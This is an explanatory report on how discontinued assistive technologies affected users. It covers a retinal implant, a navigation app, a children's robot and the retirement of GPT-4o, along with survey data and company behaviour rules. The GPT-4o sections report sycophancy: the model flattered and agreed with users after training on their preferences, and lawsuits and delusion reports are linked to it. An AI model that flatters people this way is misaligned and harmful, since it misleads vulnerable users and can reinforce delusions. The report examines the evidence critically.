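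Jeroen Perk, a Dutch user who wore his system for up to nine hours a day, dropped his processing unit in November 2020, and it shattered. He asked other European users for help. A patient who had given up the device and a doctor with a spare unit both responded, and the equipment they had kept allowed him to use his implant again by February 2021.

Barbara Campbell's Argus II implant shut down in 2013 while she was changing trains in the New York subway, and it never worked again. Second Sight was still in business and tried to repair the system, but failed. Campbell decided that surgery to remove the implant was too risky, so it is still in her eye. This is the best-known story about the Argus II, but it is not really about the device's withdrawal, because the same thing could have happened with a financially healthy company.

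Second Sight told Strickland and Harris that its smaller workforce couldn't keep up the previous level of support. Robert Greenberg, a co-founder who had left by then, said the market was smaller than expected. Terry Byland, who has an implant in each eye, told Science Friday that the engineers had done what they could until the funding ran out. A shortage of money explains the layoffs well, but it is a poor excuse for the company's silence toward users, because writing to a few hundred people costs little. Second Sight also raised $57.5 million from investors in June 2021. Yet *How an investigation gave voice to people whose bionic eye implants went obsolete* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) reports that the company told American users about its limited stock of spare glasses and processing units only after it learned that reporters were contacting its customers.

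### What happened to the users and the company

Second Sight merged with another firm in 2022 to form Vivani Medical, which focuses on implants that deliver drugs. Vivani moved the vision business into a subsidiary called Cortigent (Neurotech Reports, *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*). It then planned to make Cortigent a separate company, but postponed this during the 2025 US government shutdown. In July 2026, Vivani announced that it planned instead to combine Cortigent with ClearOne, a listed company that would take Cortigent's name (Vivani Medical, *Vivani Announces Entry into Merger Agreement*, 2026). Users can still contact Cortigent through the phone number and email address in the US device register's entry for the processing unit (AccessGUDID, *Argus II Video Processing Unit (VPU)*, 2023).

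Few people may still use the implant. According to bionic vision (2025), a news feed about such implants, Shirian, Yuan and Rachitskaya followed 13 Argus II users in a Cleveland Clinic study and found that none still used it, although nearly half would choose to have it again. People were giving up retinal implants regardless of the withdrawal. In *What do blind people "see" with retinal prostheses?*, a researcher recalls that none of 12 recipients from one study used their device two years later. Recipients found the device exhausting because they had to concentrate constantly to make sense of the flashes.

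Users stopped using the Argus II for different reasons. Linda Kirk, who got her implant in 2017, stopped after a couple of years because it distracted her more than it helped. Doerr's implant suited him, but he has mostly stopped using it too. According to Upworthy Science, he was afraid of wearing out a device that he might not be able to replace now that its maker had discontinued it, and he had come to despise the company.

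Official monitoring of the implant also ended in 2020, with the approval of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to a 2026 filing by Vivani Medical. The FDA had required the company to collect follow-up data on people from its original trial for up to ten years after surgery, and later extended this through 2019. The end of monitoring makes it harder to find out how these people fared after support collapsed. Gislin Dagnelie of Johns Hopkins University has since set up a network of clinicians who still work with Argus II users, so some users have specialists to turn to.

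### Proposals for makers of implants

Kouvas, Coenen and colleagues (2025), in *Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned*, call the premature discontinuation of such devices "neuroabandonment" and argue that it needs urgent attention. Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, points out that a bankrupt company can't support an implant for as long as someone has it, so insisting on its moral duty to do so "leads nowhere" (quoted in BioEdge). He wants patients to give informed consent to the economic risks as well as the medical ones, and to know how much control they will have over the device.

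Consent can help only people who are still deciding whether to have an implant, and even then, a person with no other treatment may accept almost any terms. Sandberg's objection is also weaker against a duty that a company must meet while it still has money.

With a reserved fund, the maker pays part of the price of each device into an account that it can spend only on supporting those devices and that its creditors can't claim. If Second Sight had set aside 2% of its American price, or $3,000, for each of the 388 recipients, the fund would have held about $1.2 million. That might have paid one or two people for several years to answer doctors' questions and refurbish processing units, but it wouldn't have covered making new implants. The company was already losing money, so it would have had to raise its price or accept larger losses.

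Neurotech Reports describes a proposal to let patients who benefit from a device apply to a fund for help with maintenance. Its backers also want American public health insurance to pay for maintaining an experimental device if the patient took part in a federally funded trial and the device relieves a severe condition that other treatments hadn't helped.

A duty to patients after a trial would matter to the six people who received the Orion brain implant in a trial partly funded by the US government. When Second Sight nearly collapsed, they worried about having an unsupported device in their brains. One had the implant removed to have an MRI scan safely. Benjamin Spencer, who had used his to shop for groceries without a cane, said he probably wouldn't have signed up if he had known what would happen. By 2024, only three of the six still had the implant. Such a duty would require the trial's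 sponsor to settle in advance who will maintain or remove the device, and who will pay. Trial participants have a particularly strong claim to this because they take risks partly to benefit later patients.

A stock of spare parts would have saved Perk three months without vision, but it couldn't have helped Campbell, because nobody can repair the part inside the eye. Open specifications would let another firm build a compatible processing unit, but with fewer than 400 potential customers, it is doubtful that any would. The safety information might have been the most useful thing to publish. If Doerr's doctors could have looked up which scans were safe with his implant, Second Sight's silence would have mattered much less to him. Publishing that information would have cost very little, and a regulator could make publication a condition of approving a device.

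### Soundscape and the people who rebuilt it

Microsoft's Soundscape app told blind people what was around them as they walked. The name of a café on the left seemed to come from the left through stereo headphones. Users could also save places as markers and hear them announced as they passed. The app didn't give turn-by-turn directions. Daniel Steinbrook, a volunteer who helped build one of its successors, thinks Soundscape felt empowering partly because users chose their own path (Steinbrook, in *Audio annotations for the real world*).

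Microsoft announced on 12 December 2022 that it would remove Soundscape from Apple's App Store on 3 January 2023 and that existing copies would stop working at the end of June. It later extended the June deadline to 30 August. In the meantime it fixed bugs but added no features. It also released the code as open source, so anyone could copy and change it. Microsoft Research's *Microsoft Soundscape* explains that it is natural to end some projects as the company's research develops. Lonergan's otherwise disappointed account from Ireland acknowledges that Microsoft had always described Soundscape as a research project.

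Many users had never thought of Soundscape as an experiment. In the comments on AppleVis' *Microsoft to Discontinue Its Soundscape App* (2022), one wrote that she had spent hours with a mobility instructor marking places she might want to go and would now have no way to find them. Another had bought audio glasses for the app. NCBI, the Irish national organisation for blind people, had helped Microsoft launch Soundscape in Ireland only 16 months before the announcement. Smith, writing for NCBI, argued that discontinuing the app went against Microsoft's mission. NCBI also offered mobility support to the people affected.

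Some users asked why they couldn't keep using the copy on their phone. The app depended on Microsoft's servers for information about nearby streets and shops, which it requested as the user walked. The map data may well have been free, since one AppleVis user had heard that it came from an open map, but somebody had to prepare it and send it to thousands of phones. A developer who looked at the code found that it relied on several services, including some from Microsoft's own cloud, and predicted that replacing them would not be easy or cheap. Anyone who took over the app also needed a paid Apple developer account to publish it, and people to keep it working as phones changed.

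At least three parties took this on. A lone developer published VoiceVista, adding features such as a "breadcrumb" mode but keeping the app's own code private. Jarnail Chudge, one of Soundscape's creators, formed Soundscape Community with partners including NCBI, according to Double Tap's *Soundscape Community Brings Popular Navigation App Back*. The Scottish Tech Army, a technology volunteer group, launched its own version under the old name on 31 August 2023. Its page, *Soundscape*, credits the Thomas Pocklington Trust with paying for the servers.

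The Scottish team took four months to turn the idea into a working service. If Microsoft had shut Soundscape down on the original date, the replacement would have arrived two months after the shutdown. Microsoft gave no reason for the extension, though one user guessed that it was meant to allow time for a successor.

The Scottish group later released an Android version, which users had wanted for years and Microsoft had never made. Users can also choose from several apps now, so they have alternatives if one shuts down. But two of the apps have nearly the same name, and the Scottish one began with donated hosting, which is a risk because a charity's priorities can change, as a company's can. It is also unclear how many people kept their old markers. Releasing an app's code doesn't automatically transfer users' saved data, and the markers may have been the most valuable part for the woman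 who had spent hours with her instructor.

Soundscape is the most successful of the three cases, but its conditions were unusually good. It had devoted users, some of them programmers, and at least one of its creators wanted to keep working on it. If an app has only a few hundred users and none of them can program, its published code may go unused.

### Moxie and the letter to children

Moxie was a small blue robot that talked with children to help them practise social and emotional skills. Its maker, Embodied, designed it with autistic children in mind and sold it for $799, according to Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust*. In December 2024 Embodied told customers it was closing. An investor who had agreed to lead a funding round had withdrawn at the last minute, and the company couldn't find another.

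When Moxie first came out, IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* reported that 90% of its processing took place on the robot. By the time Embodied closed, Moxie was using a large language model over the internet to hold conversations, according to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*. Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* identifies OpenAI as one of the companies that received children's speech. The language model probably made Moxie better at conversation, but it also meant the robot could hardly do anything once Embodied stopped paying for the service.

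Embodied told parents in its *Closing FAQs* that Moxie would probably stop working within days, though it couldn't name a date. Warranties and repairs would end, and there would be no staff to answer questions. Embodied couldn't offer refunds, but if somebody bought the company, it would try to give priority to people who had purchased a robot in the last 30 days. Anyone paying in instalments had to contact the lender, so some parents may have gone on paying for a robot that didn't work. Embodied added that its terms of service allowed it to stop at any time without notice, and that it was giving this notice as a courtesy.

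The company did consider the children, supplying a letter to help parents explain the closure. It was written in the name of the "Global Robotics Lab", apparently part of the robot's story. Popular Science describes videos of children saying goodbye to their robots. The videos make it plausible that some children were very upset, but they can't show how common such distress was, because parents chose which ones to post. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) also makes the point that the failure of an AI product can have emotional as well as financial consequences. With a definite shutdown date, parents could have gradually shortened the conversations, or arranged another way for their children to practise before the last one.

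Embodied also stated in its closing notice that Moxie could not run locally because nothing could replace its cloud services. Within about seven weeks, the company released OpenMoxie, replacement software that families could install at home and connect the robot to instead of the company's servers. Embodied may not have known in December whether its staff could finish the software, but any parent who threw the robot away after reading the notice had acted on wrong information.

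According to Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, families had to connect the robot to their Wi-Fi and install a particular update, which could take an hour, before the company's servers closed, by 30 January at the latest. They then had to follow a separate guide to set up the software. A family who had put the robot in a cupboard in December, to spare their child a prolonged goodbye, could easily have missed the deadline. Embodied offered no support and referred people with questions to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video. It also made parents responsible for complying with applicable laws.

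Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the replacement. Embodied promised only that families would no longer need its servers, and guaranteed neither the replacement's reliability nor its security. If a home installation still sends the child's words to a commercial language model, the parents have to pay for that model, and its provider can withdraw it too. There is no record of how many families got the robot talking again. Parents who were comfortable installing server software probably had much more success than those who weren't, though their children may not have needed the robot any more than other children did.

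### How the three endings compare

| | Argus II | Soundscape | Moxie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter about the phase-out in 2019, but no warning of the collapse in 2020 | Eight and a half months, after an extension | "Within days", then a final deadline about seven weeks after the announcement |
| Users' data | Scan safety advice was hard to get | Users feared losing saved places | Embodied promised to delete it or pass it to a buyer |
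| Repair | A limited stock of external parts, nothing for the implant | Bug fixes until the end of August 2023 | None |
| Running it without the company | Worked until a part broke | Needed new servers and a new app | Needed an update and home software |
| Who paid | Insurers paid for most devices, and users bore the loss | A charity and volunteers paid for continuity | Parents lost up to $799 |

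Of these aids, only the Argus II could keep working without anyone's help if its maker closed. Byland's implants still worked two years after the layoffs because the signal from the camera to his retina never passed through the company. Microsoft could turn off every copy of Soundscape at once, including those on phones in perfect condition. Anne could lose her app overnight in the same way, without anything breaking, though she would never need surgery to remove it.

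Microsoft gave the longest notice and was the only company that could easily have afforded to continue. Soundscape's users had good reason to be angry, but they were better off than the others because Microsoft could keep paying for servers while other people built replacements. Embodied could not afford a long notice period. By the time it announced the closure, the best hope for parents of children who used Moxie was the work the company's remaining staff did in the last few weeks.

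Companies therefore need to arrange continuity before they get into trouble, when they have the least reason to think about it. A young company would rather spend its money on improving the product, and customers seldom ask what will happen if the company fails. Second Sight's 2019 promise shows the risk of relying on goodwill alone. The promise may have been sincere, but eight months later the company could no longer keep it, and a reserved fund would have helped Doerr more than the letter did.

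For AI assistants, advance notice is the easiest of these measures to copy. Its length should depend on how long people need to find a replacement, as it does for doctors' patients. Soundscape's eight and a half months' notice was just enough for volunteers to rebuild a fairly simple service, and six and a half months would not have been enough for the Scottish team. An assistant that someone has spent years adjusting could take longer to replace, especially if they need help setting up the new one.

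Opening the code would help Anne less than it helped Soundscape's users, because reading her photos takes a large AI model. A charity can afford to send out map data, but running such a model for thousands of people costs far more. The company could release the model as well, though someone would still have to pay for the computers. An app that could switch to another company's model would be more practical, because it could keep working if the first model were withdrawn. The new model could still read Anne her post, though it might describe things differently or make different mistakes, and the retirement of GPT-4o showed that users don't always regard a newer model as a replacement.

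A reserve fund could be modest for an assistant like hers, because nobody has to manufacture spare parts. It would need to cover the servers and a few support staff for a fixed period, perhaps six months, and the company could add to it as more people signed up. Embodied could have put aside a small part of each $799 sale. A company that offers its app for free would have to fund the reserve from investors or paying customers.

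The company should also let people export their data in a form that another app can use. Until it does, Anne can keep her own list of the instructions she has given the app, such as the names she uses for her medicines and the way she likes directions to the oven dial, in a plain file that any phone can read aloud. The Soundscape user who marked two neighbourhoods with her instructor could have kept a list of addresses. The list wouldn't have announced them as she walked past, but she could have entered them into the next app.

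## The retirement of GPT-4o and the users who relied on it

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, some disabled users said they had lost an aid that nothing else could replace. They said this even though the withdrawal looks much milder than the end of Soundscape or Moxie. Users kept the app, their accounts and their saved chats, and only the model changed, with a newer one taking over the same day.

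GPT-4o came out in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original. Many people had therefore learned to use ChatGPT only with this model.

### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o at the same time. The programmer Simon Willison, writing as the change took effect, noted that there was no notice period and that old chats opened in GPT-5 (Willison, 2025). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored GPT-4o for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* quotes his promise of "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed the model again. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning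 after GPT-5 backlash* that OpenAI would want to warn people "just like we do in the API", the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

OpenAI next kept GPT-4o available but began routing some messages to other models. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which its system detected acute distress, to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through a question before it answers. This would happen whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, GPT-4o's users noticed that some replies seemed to come from a different model. Turley, quoted in Willison (2025), explained that ChatGPT might switch models for individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" and would say which model was active if the user asked. From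 3 October, ChatGPT sent such messages to an updated GPT-5 Instant, a quicker model that, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, now handled them just as well.

Routing was also a form of withdrawal, and was harder to plan for than a retirement because nobody could predict which message would trigger it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave individual subscribers 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it removed the model on 13 February. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using it until 3 April in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for a particular job).

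OpenAI said in the announcement that nothing was changing in the API "at this time". But it had separately given notice that in February it would close one API version of GPT-4o, the one that tracked the model in ChatGPT. Wu reports that it closed on the 17th. In August 2026 developers could still use an older version, from November 2024, but it was not quite the same model that ChatGPT's users had known.

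### Why OpenAI retired it

In its announcement, OpenAI gave several reasons for retiring GPT-4o. It said that newer models now had the warmth and creative support people had missed, and that users could adjust the models' tone. Most people had moved to GPT-5.2, and only about 0.1% of users picked GPT-4o on a given day. Retiring old models also let the company concentrate on the ones most people used.

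To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report that the Greek newspaper republished, estimates that the 0.1% figure could mean hundreds of thousands of people. The figure partly reflects how hard GPT-4o was to reach, since by then only subscribers could use it and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. It also doesn't measure how much each person depended on the model, which can matter even when few people are affected, as with the Argus II retinal implant, which fewer than 400 people ever had.

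The announcement didn't mention safety, but people briefed on the decision told the Journal that safety was part of the reason, because OpenAI had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. In October 2025, Altman had already described GPT-4o as a model that some users loved and that was harming others.

The main worry was *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them. According to people involved, OpenAI had trained updates to GPT-4o on which of two answers users preferred, and people often prefer agreement. In April 2025 the company reversed one update within days because it was too agreeable. By early 2026 a judge in California had combined 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. No court had yet ruled on the allegations. A support group, the Human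 Line Project, says that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it has collected involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was also the default model for 15 months, so it would appear in many cases even if it were no worse than other models.

Users told the Journal about equally serious benefits. Brandon Estrella, who has chronic pain, says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt and helps him manage his condition. Neither his account nor the lawsuits can show how often the model helped or harmed people.

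A short notice period would be easier to defend if OpenAI's real reason for retiring GPT-4o was that it thought the model was dangerous, but OpenAI would have had to say so. Users who heard only that the model was unpopular had good reason to ask why it couldn't stay another six months.

### What disabled users reported

Two campaigners, Duchesne and Xu, ran the only large survey of disabled people who used GPT-4o. Their *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (2025) collected 645 valid responses that December, while the model was still available to subscribers. They wrote the report for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware.

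Of 362 users with a disability or health condition, 236 (65%) called GPT-4o a significant or essential aid. Many had several conditions, including autism, chronic illness and mental illness. Among 78 autistic users, 87% said it let them communicate naturally without "translating" themselves, and 76% expected to be less able to prepare for social situations if they lost it.

Duchesne and Xu recruited people through the #keep4o hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. People who had switched to GPT-5 without trouble had little reason to visit either, so the 65% applies to disabled people in a protest movement, and the share among all disabled ChatGPT users could be far lower. Duchesne and Xu disclose how they recruited and their own use of GPT-4o as an accessibility aid.

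Among current GPT-4o users with conditions, about 90% had looked for another model to meet their needs, and 94.5% of those had found none adequate. But anyone who had found one would probably have stopped using GPT-4o and so would not have been asked. Among the survey's former users, 16 of the 47 who had used ChatGPT mainly for accessibility (34%) had found a suitable alternative, as had 38 of the 78 others (49%). Replacement was clearly hard for many of these people, but much less so than the 94.5% figure implies.

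Duchesne and Xu also argue that routing drove away the people who needed GPT-4o most. Former users were more likely than current users to rate it a significant or essential aid (75% versus 59%). However, current users first had to say whether they used it for accessibility, while former users went straight to the rating scale. About 67 current users with conditions answered no to that question, and some of them described clear accessibility benefits elsewhere in the survey. This difference in the questions might account for much of the gap.

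Among current users, 55% of those with health conditions said they had lost necessary support at a critical moment because of routing, compared with 35% of those without. Both groups came from the same protest, so anger at OpenAI may help explain why both figures are high but is less likely to explain the difference between them. However, the question was about avoiding GPT-4o at a difficult moment for fear of routing, so some of these people may have stayed away without ever being switched to another model. People with health conditions may also have difficult moments more often.

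### Why the comparison with antidepressants fails

Duchesne and Xu asked people to rate their functioning and wellbeing from 1 to 10 at three times: before GPT-4o, while they had stable access to it, and after August 2025. Users with conditions reported a rise of 4.1 points and then an equal fall. Those without conditions reported a rise of 3.0 and then a fall of 3.8, which would leave them worse off than before they used the model. Respondents gave all these ratings at once, from memory, during a campaign to save GPT-4o. Someone upset about routing might well remember the earlier period as better than it was.

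Among 255 users with conditions, those who relied more on GPT-4o reported more improvement, and the level of reliance explained 8.4% of the variation in improvement. Duchesne and Xu calculate that in antidepressant trials, the drug explains 2% to 3% of the variation in outcomes. From this comparison, they conclude that GPT-4o's effect matches or exceeds that of established treatments.

The two percentages measure different things. A drug trial assigns people at random to the drug or a placebo, so a difference between the groups shows what the drug did. Everyone in this part of the survey had GPT-4o, and the 8.4% measures only how closely people's answers to two questions were related. If 255 people rated how essential their lucky charm was and how much their life had improved since they got it, believers would rate both highly, so the charm would "explain" some of the variation without having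 done anything.

The same statistic could also miss a real benefit. If GPT-4o had raised everyone's score by exactly four points, there would be no variation for their level of reliance to explain. A trial also subtracts the improvement that people on a placebo report, which can be large. The survey had no placebo group, so its 4.1 points include recovery that would have happened anyway, the effects of other treatment and any wishful remembering.

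The survey is still a useful record of the kinds of reliance that exist. At least 236 people said they were using a general chatbot as an important disability aid, though its maker had never designed or sold it for that purpose. Many valued its predictability as well as its abilities. Of 129 former users, 103 named routing as their main reason for leaving. Some autistic adults in Zhou and colleagues' survey had similar complaints about updates.

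### What other studies found

Researchers outside the campaign have mostly studied what people posted. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts in the nine days around the first removal. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described practical dependence, such as relying on the model as a partner in a creative business, and 6% expressed both. Posts that called the change "forced" or something similar were much more likely than others to demand rights, but there were only 31 of them.

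Wu's collection is far larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has so far compared only part of its sorting with a human reader's. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 28% the lack of an equivalent and 11% personal support or a shared history of work. In 46% of the posts that made a specific demand, users called on OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they asked for access to the model.

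Only about 2% of posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Lai suggests that people who saw the model itself as their companion couldn't imagine moving it elsewhere. One user wrote of a persona named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The share is probably also low because people who had found another assistant had less reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

The protesters often said that newer models lacked empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They gave GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models the same 14 scripted conversations, five times each, and had an AI system score the replies out of ten. Average empathy scores were almost identical (8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini). GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis. In a script where a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's score for spotting the danger fell to 3.6 in the early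 messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-4o was more careful about giving advice, especially to someone having panic attacks.

These results don't rule out that users noticed a real difference. The first author's company makes the scoring system, and nobody has yet compared its scores with human ratings. GPT-5-mini is also the smallest model of its generation, and GPT-4o's subscribers could choose larger ones. More importantly, two assistants can be equally empathetic on average and still answer very differently. An autistic person who has learned how one assistant phrases things would have to learn again with the other, much as a blind person would if someone rearranged her kitchen, even if the new layout were equally good.

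Little is known about what people did after GPT-4o was retired on 13 February 2026. Duchesne and Xu sent a second survey to disabled respondents on 2 February and got 110 replies, but they closed it a week before the retirement. All 80 people who had tried GPT-5.2 as a replacement said it didn't meet their needs, but they could still go back to GPT-4o when they answered. The posts Wu studied run to the end of March, and activity declined slowly after a peak around the retirement. People may have stopped posting because they had adapted, moved to another service or lost hope. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the same people a year later how they do the tasks GPT-4o used to help with.

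### The dispute over routing

OpenAI defended routing by saying that reasoning models follow its safety rules more consistently and are harder to manipulate into breaking those rules. A person in danger may not choose the safest model, and someone with a delusion may prefer a model that affirms the delusion. Keeman and Keeman's self-harm conversation supports the general idea, although they didn't test the models OpenAI routed people to.

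VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's argument that the campaign to keep GPT-4o was itself evidence of the problem with it, because the model was so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This could be true of some users. But people also protest when they lose a good aid, as Soundscape's users did, so protest alone isn't enough to tell unhealthy attachment from ordinary dependence.

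Duchesne and Xu argue that routing denied disabled people an accommodation. In their view, a system that looks for emotional reliance can't distinguish unhealthy attachment from a disabled person's successful use of an aid. They call the gap between 55% and 35% strong evidence of disparate impact under American disability law, meaning that a rule applied to everyone hurts disabled people more. A survey of protesters is weak support for that legal claim, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. If people with anxiety or autism discuss distress more often while getting ordinary help, a system that reacts to distress will interrupt them more often.

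Part of the problem is how broadly the routing applied. OpenAI's September announcement gave acute distress as its example, but Turley spoke of sensitive and emotional topics in general. In the survey, 92% of current users reported routing when they shared personal experiences and 71% during creative writing. These users may have blamed routing for some replies that GPT-4o wrote, since ChatGPT identified the active model only when someone asked.

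OpenAI could have told users about each switch without giving up any protection. A short message naming the new model and the reason would have let people notice the change and work around it. In the second survey, 62% said they would accept safety messages that didn't interrupt them, and 94% said they would sign a waiver taking responsibility for their own use. A waiver is a poor safeguard here, though, because someone in the middle of a delusion would sign it too.

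### What continuity could mean for a model

The simplest improvement is longer notice. The table shows how much time OpenAI has given different customers.

| Change | Who it affected | Time from announcement |
|---|---|---|
| First removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | ChatGPT users | None |
| Retirement of GPT-4o, February 2026 | Individual subscribers | 15 days |
| End of GPT-4o in custom GPTs, April 2026 | Business and education customers | 64 days |
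| Retirement of GPT-4.5, June 2026 | Paying users | 30 days |
| Retirement of o3, August 2026 | Paying users | 90 days |
| Retirement of a generally available API model | Developers | At least six months |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which commits OpenAI to at least three months' notice for specialised versions but allows faster removal for safety or legal reasons. GPT-4o's subscribers got about two weeks' notice instead of the standard six months, despite Turley's comparison with the API. Organisations can also turn older models back on for a limited period while they adapt, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. A company with its own technical staff therefore gets more time than a disabled person working alone, who probably needs it more.

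When developers are told that a model will be retired, their users don't automatically find out. If the model behind Anne's photo app is due to be retired in six months, the app's maker knows, but Anne may learn this only when her letters start to sound different. The maker could give her both models for a few weeks so she can check their readings of the same medicine labels against a pharmacist's.

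Another option is to sell access to old versions. After the retirement, anyone with the technical skill to connect an app to the API could still pay for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. A subscription tier, which Duchesne and Xu suggest, would be easier for users. But OpenAI would have to keep computers and safety staff for a model few people use, and charging a fee would not prevent any harm the model was causing. When asked what would meet their long-term needs, 90% of current GPT-4o users wanted a binding commitment to permanent availability. A company that promised this would take on a cost with no end date, and Second Sight's experience shows that such a promise is worth little once the money runs out. A guaranteed minimum of several years would be more believable.

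Transferring memory and settings costs much less. ChatGPT carries its saved context over to the new model and lets users adjust warmth and tone, and OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* recommends these tools to people who miss an old one. The tools preserve the information ChatGPT has saved about a person, but not necessarily how it responds. Users can narrow that gap by saving examples. Someone who relies on ChatGPT to soften her emails could keep five before-and-after pairs she liked and give them to the next model, whichever company makes it.

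OpenAI could also release GPT-4o's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it. It released the weights of two text-only models in August 2025, and 86% of people in the second survey wanted it to do the same for GPT-4o. As with Soundscape's code, someone would have to pay for the computers. Release would also be irreversible, because no company could take the model back or add crisis detection to every copy. Some campaigners want the model to be outside any company's control, but this is also what the families suing OpenAI have most reason to fear.

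In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring a retired model back, but the commitment doesn't require it to let anyone use the model in the meantime.

### European law on changed services

Consumers in the European Union have some legal protection when a digital service changes. Article 19 of Directive 2019/770 applies when a company changes an ongoing service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, and the company must explain the change clearly and can't charge extra for it. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also give notice "reasonably in advance", in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer then has at least 30 days to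 end the contract free of charge. The directive also covers many services for which people provide personal data instead of money.

Removing one model while ChatGPT continues would probably count as a change of this kind. It is less clear whether the harm was more than minor. The directive's preamble calls for an objective assessment based on what is normal for such a service, and by that standard a newer model with better test results might look like an improvement. A disabled user would have to argue that the old model's way of responding was a main feature of what she paid for. The directive also sets no minimum number of days, so a court would have to decide whether 15 was reasonable.

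Even if she won, her remedy would be the right to cancel. That helps a customer who can easily switch services, but someone who depends on the service may need it to stay as it was. An exception in Article 19 is more useful to her. The right to cancel doesn't apply if the company lets consumers keep the unchanged version at no extra cost, so a company that expects many cancellations has a financial reason to keep the old model running. But only 0.1% of users were still using GPT-4o each day, so OpenAI had little to fear from cancellations.

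## What AI companies tell their assistants about reliance

A company that replaces a model also decides how the new one should treat people who depend on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document describing how their models should behave, which they use in training. Both companies had to decide what an assistant should do when someone keeps asking for help with a task they could learn to do alone.

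### The written rules

OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. One of its five main values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The most specific rule applies when a user has said they want to develop a skill and then asks for something that would get in the way. The model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing the task over and working on it with the model. OpenAI also warns the model not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026).

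Anthropic takes a more general approach in the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026. It considers reliance acceptable if the person would still approve of it after thinking it over. In Anthropic's example, someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn programming, so Claude should simply write it. Claude should act differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if it can reasonably infer that relying on Claude isn't in their interest.

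OpenAI's skills rule applies once the user has stated a goal, while Anthropic also lets Claude draw its own conclusions. OpenAI narrows this difference by asking its model to consider what the user would think on reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may mention that possibility, but it must not treat its prediction as a decision the user has made.

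Microsoft published a draft code for its models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. That ranking settles who can stop a model but doesn't address how much a person should rely on one for her budget.

All of these documents describe the companies' aims. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The new guidance on agency also consists of defaults, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explained that users or developers can override defaults. The company behind Anne's photo app could therefore give the same model different instructions.

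### Three people who ask for help

Maya, who like Anne is hypothetical, asks an assistant to write to her landlord about a leaking roof. She sends perhaps two formal letters a year and would almost certainly still approve of the help on reflection, so the assistant should write the letter. If she had mentioned last week that she was practising for a job with a lot of correspondence, OpenAI's rule would have the assistant ask a short question first.

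Daniel, also invented, is relearning to budget after a brain injury. He has told the assistant he wants to manage his own money again, and on Monday he asks how much he can spend on food this week. Under either company's rules, the assistant should offer to work it out with him, perhaps by asking which bills are due before Friday. But if he asks at a supermarket till with a queue behind him, he needs a number, and he can practise the sum at home. The assistant could let him overspend by five pounds, but it should point it out if he forgets to budget for the rent.

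Daniel might also choose "do it for me" every time. His injury may have made it difficult to start anything, so it would be hard to tell whether he had changed his mind about budgeting or just couldn't get started that day. His therapist might know, but the assistant sees only his messages.

Anne wants her post read aloud, which involves no skill she could practise. The test easily gets this case right, but it leaves out most of what could go wrong for her. She might fully endorse depending on the app and still trust it too much about a medicine dose. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section to the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which addresses that risk more directly than any rule about skills.

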